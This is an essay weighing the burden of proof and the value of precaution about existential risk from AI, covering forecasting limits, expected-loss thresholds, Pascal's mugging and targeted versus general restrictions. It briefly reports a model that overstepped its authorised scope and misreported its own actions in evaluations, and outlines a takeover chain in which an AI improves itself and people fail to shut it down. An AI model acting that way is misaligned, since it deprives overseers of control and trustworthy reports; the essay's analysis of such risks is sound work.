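Many sceptics cite the maxim, made famous by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If a claim starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, the evidence must be a thousand times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to bring the odds to even.

The roboticist Alan Winfield makes a related complaint in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014). He asks readers to imagine that somebody might invent faster-than-light travel within a century. After hearing enough nightmare scenarios about its misuse, they would want to stop all research on it. In his view, people who worry about runaway AI have likewise picked one unsupported hypothesis from many and frightened themselves with its consequences.

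The comparison is weaker than it was in 2014. Faster-than-light travel conflicts with well-tested physics, whereas the human brain shows that a physical system can have general capability. Companies are also spending enormous sums to build such systems. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply to the similar joke that fearing AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to the reply, a better analogy would be moving the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

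Sceptics have a stronger case for calling the extinction part of the claim extraordinary, because no technology has come close to killing everyone. But that record is weaker evidence than usual, because people could never have observed their own extinction. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, lists among researchers' "instantly regrettable remarks" the argument that machines have never killed millions of people and so never will.

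### Five ifs

Shermer's best-known argument is that doom requires many things to go wrong in sequence. He borrows his list from Winfield:

1. People build AI equivalent to a human.
2. That AI comes to understand fully how it works.
3. It improves itself until it is superintelligent.
4. It starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

In the passage that Skeptic reproduces, Winfield concludes that the risk is improbable though not impossible.

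The need for five steps doesn't by itself make the risk small, because the risk also depends on how likely each step is. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 1 in 32, or about 3%, which many people would consider alarmingly high for the end of humanity. At 80% a step, the chance is 33%, and at 20% it is about 1 in 3,000.

Shermer has also written that a failure at any point "would negate the apocalypse", but it would only rule out that particular route. If there are n independent routes, each with probability p, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is:

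P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten independent routes each had a 1 in 32 chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 27%. Real routes aren't independent, though. If all ten shared the first four steps and differed only in the last, the total would be only about 6%, because all ten would be blocked if any shared step failed. Anyone who answers Shermer by listing more scenarios therefore has to show that those scenarios don't all depend on the same few assumptions.

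Narrow AI adds routes to catastrophe that don't depend on the first three conditions. Neither a false alarm in a missile-warning system nor a virus designed with a genome model requires a machine that understands itself. These routes have their own conditions, each of which also needs evidence. But as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, we can infer little about the overall risk from blocking one pathway until somebody has examined the alternatives.

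Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer Shermer more briefly, saying that AI already does harm and that "the right machine, in the wrong hands, is a disaster". This is true, but it doesn't address Shermer's point, which was about extinction.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Reliable probabilities would make the chain easier to judge, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can provide them. They see three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic.

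One way to estimate a risk is to look at similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents, but none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Another approach is to reason from a model. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

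That leaves personal judgement. In a tournament in 2022, AI experts and professional forecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They still disagreed widely:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Professional forecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

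A forecaster's track record is no help with such small probabilities. Suppose that two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. This forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times. Yet if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly even there. With ε as the lowest figure the cautious forecaster gives, the number of forecasts it takes to tell them apart is roughly:

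- N ≈ 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score
- N ≈ 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score

These are two standard ways of grading forecasts. For ε = 0.01, N is a hundred million under the first and a trillion under the second.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of proof is "asymmetric". They argue that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so advocates of restrictions have to justify their estimates of the risk. These advocates must also answer the suspicion that the estimates are too high, since people who fear AI are more likely to go into the field. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, through policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

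They make a good case against treating 3% or 12% as a measurement. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high, so their argument isn't evidence that the risk is small. They also say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, but leave the argument for a later essay. A reader commented that this seems inconsistent with the rest. Like the estimates they criticize, this claim about existential risk from AI has no set of similar cases to support it.

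Drug regulation is also a difficult case for them, because it restricts companies before anyone knows whether a particular drug is harmful. They could answer that the harm done by many earlier drugs justifies the rule, even without evidence against the new one. By that reasoning, AI's record of smaller incidents could justify compulsory testing, but not an estimate of the probability of extinction.

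### When both sides would lose

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes describing this ignorance with two numbers instead of a single probability. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. At least one side in six has a star, and Lohn calls this fraction the "belief" in a star. Up to four in six could have one, since the three unseen sides might all be stars, and this is its "plausibility". Somebody who wanted a single probability might say one in three, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

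The same probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge. Lohn takes the example of a group of people concerned about AI who put the chance of existential catastrophe at 25%. (A group of sceptics put it 250 times lower, at 0.1%.) The 25% could mean either of these:

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete knowledge | 25% | 75% | 0% |
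| Almost no knowledge | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

In both rows, a quarter of the available evidence points towards catastrophe. But the bottom row has hardly any evidence, so anyone who had to prove that AI is dangerous would lose, and so would anyone who had to prove that it is safe. The result would depend almost entirely on who had the burden of proof.

Lohn thinks ignorance dominates in the case of existential risk from AI. That would help explain why the two camps argue so much about the burden of proof. Sceptics can be right that belief is low while their opponents are right that plausibility is high.

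### What each claim needs

"Strong AI is impossible" is a universal negative, a claim that something doesn't exist anywhere or ever. Mathematicians often prove such claims, for instance that there is no largest prime number, and physicists have excellent grounds for ruling out perpetual motion machines. The excuse people sometimes give for not supporting a universal negative, that "you can't prove a negative", is therefore wrong.

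Someone can doubt that strong AI is possible without proving that it isn't. But to conclude that AI poses no existential risk, they would have to show that strong AI is impossible, and the arguments from Gödel's theorem, intractable learning and complex systems don't establish that. The claim that people *will* build strong AI also needs support, and the existence of human brains doesn't provide it.

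The generality requirement, which holds that only general systems can pose an existential risk, is also a universal negative. It implies that no narrow system can pose such a risk, whoever uses it and whatever they connect it to. This needs an argument just as much as the claim that strong AI is impossible, although sceptics often treat it as the obvious starting point.

People who say that a particular narrow system could end humanity also have a burden of proof, and so far nobody has met it. The 16 working phages, for instance, support only the first link in the chain, design. The word "could" makes the claim look better supported than it is, because it can mean either that nobody has ruled the outcome out, which is easy to show, or that there is positive evidence for it, which is much harder to show. The claim that such a system is an existential risk factor needs fewer links and has more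 evidence.

Researchers also assign the burden of proof when they choose a null hypothesis, the claim they keep unless the evidence overturns it. RAND chose a sceptical null hypothesis, so it kept the reassuring answer when its finding on pathogens was inconclusive. If it had started from the opposite hypothesis, the same finding would have led it to keep the alarming answer.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and GPT-6.1 Astra

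Some people want to put the burden on developers by law. On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures published the Statement on Superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised it, has counted more than 71,000 signatures. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that companies could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project.

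This is the rule for new drugs applied at an earlier stage, since it would stop companies from developing the product as well as selling it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell as saying that the proposal isn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry whose own developers see a significant chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would call the developers' figures guesses. Even so, a company that says its product might kill everyone is in a weak position to object when others ask it to show that the product won't before developing it.

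The standard of proof is harder to defend. Informed people's estimates differ 250-fold, so a broad consensus could be a very long way off, and the Statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached one. Public support is a separate condition that has little to do with proof, since people could reject a superintelligence that everybody agreed was safe.

Developers already accept a burden of proof that they set themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do and the other of how it reported the actions it had taken. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI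 Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed a test, and nobody had to show that it had hurt anyone. Drugs are treated the same way, but a drug company doesn't set the standard, run the trial and judge the result all by itself, as OpenAI did. The episode is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold itself to a standard even when it loses a lot by doing so, but weaker evidence that every developer would, or that this standard is the right one for catastrophic risks.

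### What specialised models have to prove

The Statement on Superintelligence wouldn't cover narrow AI. Hardin describes the signatories as favouring controllable tools that solve specific problems in fields like health and energy, and one of them, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, wants developers to build such tools rapidly. This position makes sense if the danger comes from a machine that people can't control. But a controllable genome model is still dangerous if the person controlling it wants to make a weapon.

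Yampolskiy's rule would cover narrow AI because it applies to any system, whatever its capability or domain. Taken literally, it would also require Stockfish's developers to prove that their chess engine is safe. A workable version would need a threshold, perhaps based on the most harm someone could do with a system.

Many specialised systems must meet safety requirements before use. In the United States, software that looks for tumours in medical scans needs FDA clearance, and Waymo needs permits to run driverless cars in California. In these cases the law is stricter for narrow AI than for chatbots. But the rules cover familiar dangers, such as a missed cancer or a road accident, and they apply because medicine and traffic were already regulated.

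Such duties often don't apply to the systems that matter most for existential risk. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has special requirements for the most powerful *general-purpose* models. It exempts systems used only for military purposes and models developed solely for scientific research. A missile-warning classifier would fall under the first exemption, and a genome model might well fall under the second. Voluntary standards don't make up for this, since very few biological AI tools have any safeguards.

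Testing one product at a time can also miss harm that several products cause together, even under stricter laws. A news feed, a trading program and a face-recognition system might each pass every reasonable safety test, but the harm Kasirzadeh describes comes from their combined effect on society. Measuring that effect would take data from the companies behind all three, and none of them has a duty to collect it.

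## The costs of being wrong in each direction

When nobody can prove their case, the decision has to depend partly on how bad a mistake would be. The mistake could be a false negative, which means dismissing a real danger, or a false positive, which means guarding against one that doesn't exist.

The philosopher Heather Douglas contrasts an emergency room with a criminal court. Emergency staff treat many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out to be fine, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack could kill them. A court accepts the opposite error and lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. A doctor and a juror who are equally unsure should therefore make different decisions.

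Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, applies her point to AI. His title is a slogan for the idea that the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" and deal with present harms. Price argues that the editors can't have had the expertise to be certain enough to dismiss a doomsday, though he doesn't argue that one is likely.

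### Shuttles and airliners

Price starts with the space shuttle *Challenger* to show how low the bar should be. The shuttle exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Managers had overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

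Price thinks a technology that might threaten the whole species should be much safer than that, and suggests commercial aviation as a comparison. Commercial flights number about 100,000 a day, with about three serious accidents a year, so the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that might threaten the species.

The comparison is cruder than it looks, because Price doesn't say what counts as a "flight" for AI. One chance in 10 million per year is a very different limit from one in 10 million per new model. The comparison also leaves out the benefits. People accept the risk of flying because they want to get somewhere, so the risk they should accept depends on what they would lose by staying at home.

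Emergency room doctors also need more evidence for some decisions than for others. Chest pain alone is enough to justify a blood test, but not chest surgery. Price's slogan is about when to take a risk seriously, which is more like ordering the test. Whether to halt a technology is a different decision, and the evidence it needs depends on what would be lost by halting it.

### The threshold

A short calculation makes this precise. Suppose that a disaster would cause a loss L, and that a precaution costing C would lower its probability from p₀ to p₁. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p₀L. With it, the expected loss is p₁L, plus the certain cost C. The precaution is worth taking if:

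C + p₁L < p₀L

which is the same as:

p₀ − p₁ > C/L

For example, a $3,000 sprinkler system that protects a $300,000 house is worth buying if it lowers the chance of losing the house by more than one percentage point.

For extinction, L is at least the deaths of about 8 billion people. If each life counts as $10 million, which is roughly what American regulators use, that comes to $80 quadrillion. The thresholds are then extremely low:

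| Cost of the precaution | Worth taking if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 800 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 80 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 80,000 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 8,000 |

Counting future generations would make them lower still.

The value of a precaution depends on how much it reduces the probability of extinction. A precaution that doesn't reduce it is worth nothing, even if extinction is likely. If a precaution makes extinction more likely, for instance by shifting research to less careful groups, a larger L makes the precaution more harmful.

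### How sure is the sceptic?

Someone who believes strong AI is impossible might say that none of this matters, because the probability of disaster is zero. Price asks whether people who dismiss the risk have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to include that chance. They were writing about fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for instance by creating a black hole. Physicists had calculated that the risk was negligible. But a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the statement that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

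P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

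Such mistakes are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones do. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left a reaction involving one form of lithium out of their calculations.

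The safety case for an earlier American collider had a flaw too. It put the risk from one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Experts missed the flaw until the collider had run for five years, when two researchers noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's having survived so far. Anyone alive to check would find that it had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the mistake had done no harm.

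Physicists can be more confident than this record warrants. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at an Oxford conference. The chance that such an estimate rests on a mistake is much larger than the estimate itself.

The same formula works for strong AI. Let X be an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and let A be the statement that the sceptic's impossibility argument is sound. Suppose the sceptic is 95% sure of the argument, and would put the risk at 2% if it failed. (The 2% allows for the possibility that strong AI is impossible for some other reason, or that people build it safely.) Then:

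P(X) ≥ 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

That leaves a risk of at least 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Price's limit of 1 in 10 million. To meet that limit, the sceptic would have to be 99.9995% sure of the argument. Even 95% is generous, because the arguments against strong AI have known gaps, and mathematicians have sometimes accepted flawed proofs for years.

The first half of the formula matters as well. P(X|A) is the risk from AI if strong AI really is impossible, and it is zero only if narrow systems, and broad ones that fall short of strong AI, carry no risk at all. Suppose they carry a risk of 1 in 2,000, again an invented number:

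| Confidence in the impossibility argument | Risk if the argument fails | Risk even if it holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.025% | about 1.03% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.048% | about 0.15% |
| 99.9% | 0.002% | 0.05% | about 0.052% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The more certain a sceptic of strong AI is, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from limited systems. Someone who is completely certain has no reason to worry about strong AI, but should be at least as interested as anyone else in the risks from genome models and missile-warning software.

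Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument nearly always raises a risk estimate that is close to zero, because even if the argument overstated the risk, the estimate has hardly any room to fall. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower an estimate of 99%, so people who are almost certain of doom can't use the formula to support their view.

Independent arguments would help the sceptic. If two arguments each had a 5% chance of failing, and one failing didn't make the other more likely to fail, the chance of both failing would be only 0.25%. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way. It argued that any black holes would evaporate. It also argued that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, which would make cosmic rays a good test of their safety. Finally, it argued that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter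 or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The main arguments against strong AI aren't independent. For example, the fact that evolution produced people counts against both van Rooij's argument and Landgrebe and Smith's, so if one fails, the other probably does too.

### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities of enormous losses count for so much, anyone who can describe a large enough disaster seems able to demand almost anything. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the offer until even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth makes the trade look good.

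The threshold, C/L, approaches zero as L grows, so someone can justify precautions by describing a worse disaster, without offering better evidence that it will happen.

A newer version, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, is harder to dismiss. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint, and appeals to plausible claims about humanity's long future instead of making an absurd promise. That future could contain an enormous number of people, and everyday actions could have some minute effect on it.

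Price accepts that this worry is reasonable in general, but says it isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". An entry on an effective altruism website, also called *Pascal's mugging*, makes the same distinction, noting that people sometimes misapply the label to any case with high stakes, however probable the outcome.

Ord and colleagues have an answer for cases where the probability really is tiny. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But since there is no plausible way for it to do so, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. The same is true of buying a stranger a pint, at least if one has no idea whether it would make disaster more or less likely.

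These replies work well for the 1 in 1,000 chance above, but less well for a particular narrow system. A genome model could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe, so the pencil argument doesn't apply, but the chance that this one model leads to extinction might be one in a billion or less. Under the thresholds in the table, it would still be worth spending many millions of dollars on it, and on every similar model. It seems sensible to trust the calculation less as the probabilities get smaller, though nobody has found an uncontroversial rule for when to stop trusting it.

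### Invented probabilities

Price's answer to the mugger depends on the claimed probabilities being roughly right. But as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, nobody has a reliable way to estimate them. The 95% and the 2% in the calculation above are invented. Ord and colleagues admit that even for the collider, "we really have very little idea" of the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails.

Price replies that this difference between AI and the shuttle is one of degree. NASA's engineers had no large statistical trials either. When people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the choices, they must use rough expert judgements because there is nothing better.

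The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that this is always possible, because people can sometimes list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities (*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, 2024). This is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. Treating all the possibilities as equally likely doesn't help, because that is just another assumption.

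Regulators can sometimes decide whether to adopt a rule without knowing how likely each outcome is. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it, because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. This is called break-even analysis. It doesn't work if the benefits of a precaution could be anywhere from zero to the survival of humanity.

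Another approach is the maximin rule, which says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will get you either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B looks like the better choice. Gardiner defends the rule under three conditions, which come from the philosopher John Rawls:

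- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- The worst outcome is unacceptable.
- People care little about what they give up by avoiding it.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, which excludes the mugger's threat. AI plausibly meets the first two conditions, so a lack of probabilities doesn't by itself defeat the case for precaution. The third condition is more difficult.

### What precaution costs

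In Scientific American, RAND's Michael Vermeer argues that shutting down AI as a precaution makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits. He says they do care, and shouldn't forgo those benefits to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe".

This argument is incomplete, because people can want benefits that aren't worth the risk, and "highly uncertain" doesn't mean improbable. Still, Vermeer is right that C could be enormous. The threshold table measured C in dollars, but C would also include lives lost because of a halt. Suppose a halt delayed medical advances that would have saved 80 million people, somewhat more than the number who die in a year. That is 1% of everyone alive, so the halt would have to lower the probability of extinction by more than one percentage point to be justified. The sceptic's 1 in 1,000 would then be far too small.

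That result holds only if future generations don't count. If they do, L is much larger and the threshold falls again. But a permanent halt might also deprive those generations of the benefits of general AI, so their interests belong on both sides of the comparison.

In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) raises the more basic problem that a halt might not remove any risk. He argues that governments couldn't verify a worldwide ban, because there are many routes to strong AI and research on it "can be done in a garage". If only the United States gave up the technology, rogue states would have more incentive to develop it. McGinnis, a law professor, proposes instead that the government fund research into AI that is safe for people, with panels of scientists choosing the projects, much as they do in medicine.

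If he is right, no value of L can justify a halt. But the premise about garages no longer fits the most capable general models, which companies now train in huge data centres that are hard to hide. His point about rival states is as strong as before, and verification would still be difficult, but it is now at least possible to say what inspectors would look for.

Sunstein's best-known criticism is of precaution as a general rule (*Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, 2003). The strongest version of the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein calls this version "literally paralyzing" because regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids both.

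*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It uses a weaker version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when the harm may be irreversible. This version avoids the paralysis of stronger ones, but it leaves open which measures states should take, and most of the disagreement is about that.

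In his 2024 paper, Sunstein tries to say when precaution against the worst case is justified. The case for it is best when:

- the worst outcome without the precaution is much worse than the worst outcome with it, and
- people don't lose a great deal by taking it.

The case for maximin is weakest when the precaution is very expensive, rules out large benefits or creates uncertain dangers of its own. A society that spent whatever it took to eliminate one possible catastrophe might have nothing left for the next, or for harms that are almost certain to happen. False positives have also happened before, and they can last for decades. Sunstein notes that two older examples of technologies that supposedly called for maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, are now badly dated as examples.

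He is still closer to Price than one might expect. When the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, and he includes AI among his examples. If people take too many precautions as a result, he writes, "well, so be it". He doesn't say these measures should include a halt, and his own conditions count against one, because he expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains.

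### What people would lose without narrow AI

The benefits of strong AI are mostly predictions, but people can already measure those of narrow AI. One of the best examples is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

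| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

So in this trial, radiologists with AI found more of the cancers without raising more false alarms. The 12% drop in cancers between screenings could easily be chance, but Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI did no worse on this measure, and they succeeded. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

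The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of scanner and fairly experienced radiologists. It measured how many cancers the radiologists found, but not how many lives that saved. Even so, it is much better evidence than anyone has about what strong AI would do for medicine. A rule that treated all narrow AI as a potential existential risk would give up benefits like these to prevent a catastrophe that an AI that reads mammograms has no plausible way of causing.

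A sensible precaution against one narrow AI system doesn't have to restrict others, because the systems are separate. A government can restrict genome models trained on human viruses without affecting AI for breast screening, or even genome models like Evo 2, which Arc Institute trained without such viruses. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* recommends sector-specific rules for a similar reason, to reduce the danger while keeping the benefits.

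### One hazardous model or all general AI

Using the earlier value for L, the difference between a targeted restriction and a general halt is very large. The costs and effects in this table are invented:

| | Guarding one hazardous type of biological model | Halting general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $10 trillion |
| Reduction in the probability of extinction | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
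| Value of that reduction | $80 billion | $80 trillion |
| Value compared with cost | 80 times | 8 times |

Both measures pass the test, and the halt does far more good in total, so the cheaper, targeted measure isn't a substitute for it. But the case for the halt is fragile. If the halt also caused 80 million deaths, its total cost would be more than $800 trillion, ten times its value. If rival states ignored it, its value might be zero. The targeted measure would still be worth taking if it cost 50 times as much, or if it removed only a fiftieth as much risk.

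People can therefore reject a halt and still support targeted precautions, which need much weaker evidence. Vermeer, for example, favours investing in AI safety research even for people who don't believe in the risk of extinction, because the same work reduces smaller, more certain harms. When a precaution's other benefits at least cover its expense, nobody has to estimate the probability of extinction to justify it.

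Screening orders for synthetic DNA is similar, since it also makes smaller attacks harder. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree before officers treat a missile warning as real is similar too, though its drawback is delay. Each precaution needs its own estimate of C.

Targeting has two weaknesses. It only works when someone can identify the hazardous system, so it does little about Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

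The other weakness is that McGinnis's garage fits narrow models better than it fits today's leading general ones. A biological model can be small enough to run on modest equipment, and once a developer has released it openly, nobody can take back the copies. This makes the two kinds of mistake unequal, which the threshold doesn't account for. If a government restricts a model that turns out to be harmless, it can lift the restriction a year later, and researchers will have lost a year. If it allows the release of one that turns out to be dangerous, it may have no chance to correct the mistake.
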